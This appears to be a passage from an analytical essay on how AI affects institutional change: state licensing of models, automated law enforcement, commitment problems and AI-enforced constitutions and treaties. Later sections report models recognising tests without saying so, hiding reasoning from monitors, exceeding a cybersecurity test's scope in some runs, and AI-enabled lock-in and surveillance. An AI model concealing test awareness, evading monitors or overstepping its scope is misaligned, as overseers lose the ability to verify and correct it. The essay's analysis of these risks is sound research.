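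A state that licenses every model can remove most of these safeguards. It can require the same omissions from all of them, so that comparing their answers doesn't reveal what is missing. In 2024, 238 AI services completed China's filing process, but having many suppliers offers little protection if they all have to follow the same political rules. The state can also block foreign alternatives, as China began to do with ChatGPT in February 2023. If it also controls the press, it can fill the web with official text and remove criticism before the next models train on it. These methods then reinforce each other, because people don't see the alternatives, no organised opposition counters the state's persuasion, and new models learn the same omissions and official views from their training data.

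A democracy could license AI models only for safety, for example by testing whether they help people build weapons, without regulating their political answers. But a later government could add conditions on political content without building a new licensing system, so the limits on what a licence can require matter as much as the first government's intentions.

Even a state with full control over its models can't be sure what people believe. If assistants avoid criticism and users know that someone may be reading their questions, officials see the same calm whether people approve, have given up or are waiting for a chance to object. Ferrara notes that people are more likely to challenge an arrangement when it looks unstable and an alternative is easy to imagine. Licensing may therefore keep a settlement in place for longer, but leave its rulers with little warning before people stop accepting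 it.

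## Automated enforcement and the room for gradual change

People can regard a law as legitimate and still break it every day. Van Doren warns in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement* that anyone who drove at the 55-mile-per-hour speed limit on Interstate 270 in suburban Maryland would risk being hit from behind. Enforcement slack is the gap between a rule as written and how officials apply it. Van Doren suggests calling strict laws with weak enforcement "optimal hypocrisy", since activists get the strict law they asked for and everyone else can mostly ignore it.

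Slack in enforcement also keeps the average penalty per offence low. If cameras catch every speeding driver where the police used to catch one in a thousand, that average rises a thousandfold, even though the law has not changed. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, point out that legislators probably wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would take a lot of work.

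### Why institutions change in the gaps

Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, expect slow change to begin in the "soft spots" between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement. No rule can cover every situation, its drafters can't foresee how later generations will use it, and other people often enforce it. In 1964, for example, the US Congress deliberately gave its new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission very weak powers. The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly, which produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

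Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four modes of change:

- Displacement replaces old rules with new ones. It can be slow, as when market institutions in China gradually drew people away from state-controlled ones.
- Layering adds new rules to old ones. European conservatives could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary private pensions alongside them.
- Drift changes a rule's effect because conditions change and the rule doesn't. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by not moving parliamentary seats to the cities as voters moved there.
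- Conversion puts an unchanged rule to a new use. One line of the US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and it served as the basis for labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights laws in the 1960s.

The most likely mode of change depends on whether defenders of the rule can veto changes to it and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing it.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
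|---|---|---|
| Strong vetoes | Layering | Drift |
| Weak vetoes | Displacement | Conversion |

Opponents who face strong vetoes can't replace a rule or openly reinterpret it, so they add to it or let it decay. If vetoes are weak, they can replace it, though loose wording may let them reinterpret it instead.

### Taking the discretion away

If AI systems applied every rule exactly as written, every institution would move to the left-hand column of the table. Conversion would become much harder, because it requires someone who is free to interpret old rules in new ways. A system that brought only the cases Congress had in mind in 1964 would have left the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as weak as its designers intended.

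The table also implies that drift would become rarer, which is only partly right. AI could end the kind Mahoney and Thelen describe in which officials neglect a rule, as when American workplace safety depends on how vigorously each administration enforces the same law. But their Japanese example doesn't depend on discretion, since officials could count every vote correctly in districts that no longer matched the population.

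Exact enforcement may make this second kind of drift worse. If a benefit is limited to people who earn less than $20,000 a year and nobody updates the threshold, 3% annual inflation will reduce its real value to about $11,000 after 20 years. Small acts of leniency keep many ageing rules tolerable. A sympathetic caseworker might approve someone who earns $300 over the limit, but a system that applies the threshold exactly will not.

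If automated systems enforce a rule exactly, people who dislike it have to get it amended or repealed, and their chances depend on who can block the change. Where a simple majority can change the law, exact enforcement may speed up reform, because nobody can quietly escape a bad rule and even influential people have a reason to fight it. Where several bodies have to agree, the rule may outlast its purpose by decades. Automated enforcement therefore probably makes easily changed laws less durable and entrenched laws more durable. The effect on entrenched laws would be greatest for a constitution that AI systems enforced.

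Voters can also reject automated enforcement of a rule without changing the rule itself. Hartzog and colleagues describe a campaign in Arlington, Texas, that forced a vote on red-light cameras, which 59% of voters chose to ban. Iowa City drafted an ordinance that forbids automated traffic enforcement unless an officer is present, sees the offence and issues the ticket in person. Both cities wanted to restore the leeway drivers had before automated enforcement, while keeping it illegal to run a red light.

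Other cities have kept their cameras, and drivers have adjusted. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) reports that speeding at New York's fixed camera sites had fallen by 73% on average by December 2021. *Data Enforced* (2021) found that at 29 sites in Washington, D.C., the share of passing vehicles that received a citation fell from 1.18% in the first month to 0.79% after a year. Some drivers may only have learned to brake near the cameras. Still, once most people are used to obeying a rule, they have less reason to campaign against it.

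### Does progress need undetected rule-breaking?

Hartzog and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's argument that social change sometimes requires people to break the law, and they give Henry David Thoreau, Mahatma Gandhi and Martin Luther King as examples. But these men mostly broke the law openly, and their arrests helped make their case. Better detection would therefore hardly have stopped them, though a system that made the offence physically impossible might have. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that Hartzog called perfect prevention even more problematic than perfect enforcement.

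People who broke the law in private are better evidence for Schneier's argument. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967. Many men had relationships anyway, and friends and relatives who knew about them could see that the law punished something harmless. If every offence had led to a prosecution, far fewer people would have had that experience when Parliament debated the law. But incomplete enforcement may also have kept the law in force longer, since men with money and discretion could often avoid prosecution and had less need to fight for repeal.

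Slack also allows corruption and unequal treatment. Mahoney and Thelen recount that con men in Kenya sold forged land documents to people who trusted the new system of land records. Politicians neglected the problem and offered to protect people's property in exchange for political support. *Detecting Racial Bias in Speed Discounting* (2010) examined Boston officers' practice of writing a lower speed on a ticket than they had observed. Minority officers were harsher than white officers on all drivers, and especially on minority drivers, so two people driving at the same speed could get different fines depending on who stopped them.

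Camera enforcement leaves police less room to favour some offenders over others, though officials still decide which neighbourhoods get cameras. Hartzog and colleagues, who want to preserve slack in enforcement, accept that removing police discretion has advantages in some areas. The case for slack is strongest for private conduct that harms nobody else and much weaker for land records, taxes and the use of force, where slack mainly benefits people with influence over officials.

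### One speed limit, 52 programs

The argument so far depends on a machine being able to apply a rule exactly as written. Lisa Shay, Hartzog and two colleagues tested this with a simple rule, the speed limit. They gave 52 programmers the speed records from an hour-long commute and the speed limits on the route. Each programmer worked alone and wrote a program to issue mock tickets.

Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes an experiment in which one group had to implement "the letter of the law". A second group received a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked, and a third also had the specification explained in person. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets for the same journey ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. A typical driver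 could get more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route that never had more than two police cars.

The programmers disagreed because a speed limit leaves many details unspecified, such as how to count offences and how much tolerance to allow. Suppose a car records its speed once a second and goes slightly over the limit five times, for two minutes each time. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets, one that treats each stretch as an offence issues five, and one that allows a tolerance of ten miles per hour may issue none. The Prius also went over the limit on hills with its cruise control set exactly to the limit. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one said no, and the other wanted a secret exemption for herself.

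Automation moves discretion from the officer at the roadside to whoever writes the program or its specification. The tolerance a programmer chooses applies to every driver, whereas an officer decides one case at a time. Because the program applies that tolerance consistently, people can mistake it for the law itself.

More complicated laws leave even more to the designer. In a small study that *ICAIL 2021* summarises, three people encoded the same legislation, and their rules were at first only 16% similar, later rising to 38%. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legal texts, reports that lawyers in French agencies write a detailed specification that settles how to interpret the statute, and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute.

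These choices can also protect a supplier's market position. If a town's interpretation of its parking rules exists only in one company's code, a new supplier will probably issue different tickets, and the town will have to explain why. A public specification would remove most of this obstacle to switching, because any supplier could implement it.

### How Robodebt undermined itself

In Australia, a choice of this kind eventually led to the end of an enforcement scheme. Unemployment benefits there depended on what people earned each fortnight. From 2015, the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, compared the earnings people had reported with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply proof, the system spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

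A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose their job and claim benefits for the second half. Their income for the year would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Even if they had reported everything correctly, the system would count A$13,000 as undeclared earnings from their time on benefits.

Staff used to check about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves. The automated system sent roughly that many notices every week, and recipients had to find years-old payslips to show that they owed nothing.

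Robodebt treated average income as actual income, which nothing in the law allowed. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would need new legislation, but officials went ahead without it. Robodebt was therefore closer to conversion than to exact enforcement of the existing rule, and officials made the change through software, without a vote. Automation takes the power to convert a rule away from caseworkers but leaves it with the people who specify the system.

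Appeals helped individuals without correcting the scheme. In 2017 members of an administrative tribunal began ruling that averaging could not prove a debt, but the system kept averaging. The government didn't appeal these rulings, and because they were unpublished, most other recipients never heard of them.

In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful. It had calculated hundreds of thousands of other debts the same way, so those were hard to defend too. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

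Automation made Robodebt powerful but also fragile. Human caseworkers make different mistakes, so each victim has to fight a separate case. Robodebt repeated the same mistake, which gave its victims a shared grievance and allowed one test case to discredit the method for everyone. This is self-undermining feedback in Greif and Laitin's sense, although it took about four years to stop a scheme that was unlawful from the start.

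Other automated schemes have failed in similar ways. *The Automated State* (2024) refers to Michigan's unemployment system, cuts to home care in Arkansas and the child benefits scandal that made the Dutch government resign in 2021. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that programmers built wrong rules into American benefits systems, more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose. The systems often kept no record of why they had cut someone's payments, which made their decisions hard to challenge. These failures became public, but a system that takes $10 too much from everyone might never provoke a test case.

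### Facial recognition in London

Newer systems use AI to find people as well as to calculate what they owe. London's Metropolitan Police use cameras that check the faces of passers-by against a watchlist. The force reported that in the year to September 2025, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and led to 962 arrests, with ten false alerts.

That is one false alert for roughly every 300,000 faces, or about one for every 96 arrests. The first rate measures the risk to a passer-by, which is small, and the second is more useful for judging how far an officer should trust an alert. Neither rate includes the wanted people the cameras missed. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which justifies checking for bias, though there are too few cases to measure it.

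People can appeal against a wrong parking ticket, but a wrongful stop is over before they can complain about it. Officers wrongly stopped Shaun Thompson after an alert in 2024, and he had to take the police to the High Court. The main safeguard is the officer who looks at the person and decides what to do. Human checks can catch many doubtful cases. Hartzog and colleagues describe a police officer in Modesto, California, who reviewed about 40 possible red-light violations a day and rejected around 20% of them, or about eight a day, because he gave drivers the benefit of any doubt.

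An officer in London can still let someone go, but has less say over whom to look for. Other people in the force decide who goes on the watchlist, where the cameras are placed and how close a match has to be. A change to the watchlist affects every deployment that uses it, and the public is much less likely to notice it than a change in how officers behave on the street.

### Can a language model restore the slack?

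Programmers must write exceptions into conventional enforcement software in advance. The ACLU's *Extreme Traffic Enforcement* describes a driver who pulled into an intersection at a red light to let an emergency vehicle pass and got a ticket in the post a week later. A language model that could examine the video and the purpose of the rule might well have cancelled the ticket. Such review would fix a real weakness because, as *The Rule of Law or Robots* argues, any legal text, applied literally, can depart from the law it is meant to record.

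Someone still has to decide how much weight the model should give to a law's purpose, and there is no neutral setting in public opinion to copy. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes an experiment with more than 5,000 people in 15 countries and concludes that it depends. An agency that writes the model's instructions can make the model lenient towards small businesses this year and strict next year without asking the legislature.

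Suppose 1,000 inspectors enforce a rule and 5% of them start reading it in a new way. Their colleagues, the courts and the public can see how the new reading works when those 50 inspectors apply it. If a single model with a single set of instructions makes all the decisions, either every case gets the new reading or none does. The model can still make lenient exceptions in individual cases, but change can no longer start with a few people lower down. Language models would therefore restore much of the discretion that protects people from absurd results, while centralising the discretion to reinterpret rules, which lets institutions evolve.

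That outcome depends on how governments set up the systems. They could let cities or regional offices write their own instructions, which would restore some of the variety and some of the unequal treatment. They could also publish the instructions, much as Shay, Hartzog and their colleagues wanted the code of enforcement systems to be open to inspection. More broadly, Hartzog and colleagues propose that whenever a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should deliberately keep human judgement and some inefficiency at another, such as appeals.

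Appeals would do more if a successful appeal also changed the system. A central model makes this easier because one correction can reach every similar case. If the Australian government had been required to apply the tribunal's 2017 rulings to everyone, it would have stopped averaging incomes more than two years before it conceded in court.

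## Commitments that AI systems verify and enforce

A government can promise to correct its automated systems after every successful appeal, but its successor may not keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can also stop two rivals from reaching a settlement. Both may prefer a deal to a fight, but if one is about to become much stronger, the other cannot be sure its rival will keep the deal afterward.

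Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that an inability to make binding commitments can start a war even between states that understand each other perfectly. As an illustration (the numbers are not Fearon's), suppose states A and B are dividing something that yields 100 a year, and both value next year's income at 90% of this year's. Owning all of it forever is then worth 1,000 today. A war would give the winner everything and cost each side 200. B would have a 60% chance of winning this year, but A is growing fast, and from next year B's chance will be only 30%.

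If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 1,000 − 200, or 400, while A can expect 200. A permanent even split would give them 500 each, so both should prefer it. But next year B could expect only 100 from a war, and A could then cut B's share to 10 a year, which is worth just as much. Even if A let B have everything in the first year, B would get 100 plus the 90 that its later share is worth today. B therefore attacks. In general, it does so if

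δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight on next year's income, and c is B's cost of war in years of income. Here the left side is 0.23 and the right side is 0.02.

B fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to attack. Fearon sees this fear in 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more.

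*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Companies can have the same problem. A developer might promise legislators to accept strict rules once its models become dangerous, but by then it may be rich enough to fight those rules.

### Entrenchment that depends on people

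Within a country, the usual remedy is formal entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Thirteen of the 50 states can therefore block an amendment, and the 13 smallest contain less than 5% of the population. A group that expects to lose the next election can accept a deal written into such a constitution, because a bare majority can't undo it.

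But supermajorities can change their minds. Americans banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban with another in 1933. Courts can strike down laws that conflict with an entrenched rule, but judges can also change how they interpret the rule. The US Supreme Court found a constitutional right to abortion in 1973. In 2022, after the court's membership had changed, it ruled that the same text contained no such right.

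Treaties are usually weaker still, because no higher authority can force countries to comply, and many treaties let a country leave. The United States left its Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. All these arrangements last only as long as enough legislators, judges and officials support them.

### Storing a constitution in a model

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI could end this dependence on people. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think that with AGI, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they don't claim that anyone will.

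The argument starts with exact storage. Writing preserves only a little of what its authors thought, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma created by modern technology. An AI model could discuss a rule at length with the people who established it, then answer questions about new cases long after they died. Computers can copy such a model exactly, and error-correcting codes repair small faults before they accumulate.

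The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He compares the stored model to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means.

Exact copying preserves a goal along with anything unclear in it. In 1791 Alexander Hamilton argued that the Constitution let Congress create a national bank, and James Madison argued that it didn't. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating one. If a court could consult stored copies of the two men on this question, the answer would depend on which founder it asked and on the year in which Madison was copied.

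### Making AI pursue the stored values

The stored values also need AI systems that will act on them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, but they think a dominant institution would face an easier version. It would need only human-level systems and could tolerate a model that shared most of its founders' values. It could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could stop anyone else from using faster, unaligned AI.

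Only an institution that has already won has that last advantage. A government that is still racing a rival has no time for slow methods, and it would probably need very capable AI to become dominant. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger writes that most current models are fairly well aligned but that he is very worried about future ones. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with the wrong goals to end up in charge. The founders' values would then not last, but people might still be unable to change the outcome.

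### Checking for drift

Even a well-aligned system has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping an unchanged copy of the original system. For each important decision, the institution could start from this copy, tell it only what it needs to know and erase what it learned afterward. It could also brief several copies differently and check whether they agree. Systems that do routine work could return to a tested state periodically, and less experienced copies could supervise those that had to work on a problem for longer. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that this treatment could seriously wrong the systems if they have morally relevant experiences.

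These checks work best while the world stays familiar to the copies. A copy that stopped learning a century ago would need a long briefing before it could judge a dispute about a new technology, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the verdict. If copies that heard the same arguments in a different order reached different verdicts, the institution couldn't easily tell which had drifted. The programmers disagreed widely even about how to enforce a speed limit, which is much simpler than the rules these copies would have to interpret.

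Finnveden and colleagues suggest that in such cases the institution could fall back on an option that is safe but not the best, and keep its AI systems away from the arguments that caused the trouble. In the extreme, it could halt philosophical or even technological progress to prevent unfamiliar cases from arising. This would probably keep its values stable, but everyone under its rule would lose whatever benefits that progress would have brought.

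### Staying in control

Past governments have fallen to foreign armies, succession struggles, new technologies and revolts. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could avoid all of these. It would have no foreign rival, its AI staff wouldn't age, and it wouldn't depend on soldiers who might mutiny. If necessary, it could assign an AI system to watch each person.

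Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output. If computing per dollar improves by 30% a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for AI chips, the annual cost would fall to $7 trillion in about 18 years. Finnveden and colleagues expect much lighter surveillance to be enough, perhaps only what is needed to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for space.

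The assumption of uncontested power is hard to satisfy. AI developers' leads have lasted months, and an institution that froze its own AI to avoid drift would have to stop everyone else from building anything better. The economist Robin Hanson considers it normal for values to change over history. His 1998 paper on space colonisation described how competition would favour whichever colonists spread fastest, whatever their founders had wanted. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if AI can pursue any goal equally well, values will have much less effect on who wins. That seems only partly right, because someone who only wants to expand will still devote more resources to expansion than someone who also wants to enjoy life.

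The writer Holden Karnofsky takes AI-driven lock-in seriously, but in 2021 he described it as a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. Finnveden and colleagues consider the parts of their case about exact storage and resistance to disruption solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, since they can't rule out every way a system's goals might change. They are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by stagnating completely.

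### Ten copies and one shared cause

Their case for exact storage also relies on keeping copies in many places. Suppose an institution has ten copies of its founding model, each with a 1% chance of being lost in any year, and replaces any lost copies at the end of each year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Over a million years, the chance is about one in 100 trillion.

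Suppose that a war or a malicious software update has a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying every copy at once. That is 100 trillion times as likely as ten separate accidents, and the chance of it happening at least once in a million years is about 63%. An eleventh copy would make the separate accidents 100 times less likely, but it would not reduce the risk from causes that the copies share, which is nearly all the risk that remains.

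Finnveden and colleagues accept that only small hardware faults are likely to be independent. Among outside threats, they are most uncertain about hacking, which could do worldwide damage if one institution controlled everything.

Copies of an AI system are also less able to correct one another when the same problem can affect all of them. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and comparing a newer system with the original won't reveal a mistake that the original already made. Someone with the authority to update every copy could compromise them all, even if they are stored on different continents.

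### Treaties with an AI enforcer

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use an AGI to preserve a constitution. It would train the AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give it authority over the AI systems and robots that make up the army and police. Those systems would obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal systems and refer disputes to the AGI. A country without global dominance could do the same within its borders.

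Two countries could also set up an AI-enforced treaty. In Fearon's model, war breaks out because no third party can guarantee the deal, and a jointly designed enforcer might be that third party. Both sides would have to be able to confirm that every military and police AI in either country would uphold the treaty. In practice, they would need to do at least the following:

- Declare all such systems, and be able to find any that the other side has hidden.
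- Confirm that the model they inspected is the one in use, and that nobody has retrained it or given it new instructions since.
- Predict what it will do in a crisis that no test has reproduced.
- Let the other side's inspectors examine secret military systems.

Inspectors can check whether two copies of a model are identical by comparing short digital fingerprints of the files. Governments find it much harder to accept a rival looking inside a military model. Fearon describes a similar difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan knew that its army was stronger than Russia believed, but couldn't prove this without revealing how it planned to win, which would have made winning less likely. A government that opened its military AI to inspection might show its rival how to defeat it.

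The two countries also face the commitment problem while they are building the enforcer. If A will overtake B before the system is ready, A can abandon the project once it is ahead. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes prevent a war by limiting or giving away some of its new strength. In AI, the rising state might share chips or access to its best models until the enforcer was working, but it would have to trust its rival not to use them against it.

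### What anyone can verify today

MacAskill expects advances in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, to let inspectors learn what a model will do. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from the kind of research such inspections would need. The team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

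Translating a model's internal activity into words has proved easier than explaining it completely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part tool. One part turns a snapshot of the model's internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both parts for accurate reconstruction, which encourages descriptions that contain a lot of information about the original numbers.

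Researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A treaty inspector would want to know this, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only until the test is over. However, the tool's training doesn't directly reward it for producing true descriptions. Lindsey reports that such tools already support some of Anthropic's production monitors but aren't reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

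Inspectors could also read the reasoning that models write down, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers still don't understand the limits of many monitoring techniques well, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

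METR's review of Anthropic's safety claims shows that even a cooperative inspection falls far short of what a treaty would need. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the company was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The parties to a treaty couldn't take reassurance from low capability, because the AI system enforcing it would have to be capable of controlling an army.

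Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes, and might change suddenly as they grow. METR's reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of this report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a government would hardly accept those terms from a military rival.

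Models also still exceed their instructions. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A rate measured without those safeguards is weak evidence about ordinary use, but an AI enforcer that controlled the police would have wide freedom to act and nobody above it to correct it.

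In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers it premature to talk about "verifying" companies' commitments to slow AI development, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. That seems right for commitments about how models will behave. Verifying commitments about physical things is more realistic, since inspectors can count a data centre's chips and measure its power use without knowing what its models would do. AI could help them by searching satellite images for undeclared sites, and people could check what it found. An agreement based on these checks could limit how much computing power a country uses for AI, but it couldn't guarantee how the resulting models would behave.

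### Promises with an end date

Better verification would make entrenchment more useful and more dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking over permanently, and that people might reasonably want to entrench basic human rights. They suggest an institution could resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. MacAskill thinks some AI-enforced treaties would benefit both sides by preventing wars, though the treaties need not last forever.

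The same methods would protect a bad rule equally well. The US Constitution originally barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and it forbade any amendment of that clause until then. Congress passed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day it could. Without the end date, opponents of the trade would have needed a constitutional amendment to stop it, and the slave states could have blocked one.

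An end date also shifts the burden of winning a vote from a rule's opponents to its supporters. Suppose 45% of legislators support an AI-enforced rule. If repeal takes a two-thirds vote, the rule survives, because only 55% oppose it. If the rule expires unless a majority renews it, it ends, because its supporters are short of a majority.

A temporary guarantee can solve a commitment problem. In the example with states A and B, suppose an enforcer guarantees B half the income for a fixed period, after which A can use its full strength. B prefers this to war if the guarantee lasts at least 14 years, because B gives little weight today to income after that. If B gets 70% of the income, seven years is enough. States that care more about the distant future would need a longer guarantee, but not necessarily a permanent one. The parties could also use those years to learn how well the enforcer works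 before deciding whether to renew the guarantee.

Temporary arrangements can become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. They did so openly, at a conference the treaty required. MacAskill worries about rulers who extend their own power. A government that has secured ten years in office could use them to secure the next 20, then another 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

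To last, such a government would have to get safer at each stage. If every stage has a 10% chance of failure, the chance of completing ten stages is only 35%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance of never failing is about 81%. Finnveden and colleagues suggest the risk might fall because people may build surveillance and central enforcement just to survive a period of very rapid change, and extending these systems afterwards may take little extra effort.

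An end date therefore needs protection from whoever would benefit from an extension. A treaty could require each country to renew the enforcer's mandate separately, and a constitution could require a new legislature to approve any extension, so that the officials who run the enforcer can't extend the mandate themselves. The enforcer must also stop on the agreed date, and whether it will is as hard to verify as the rest of its behaviour. Each country would also have to keep enough trained soldiers, police and judges to take over, even though they might have little to do for 14 years.
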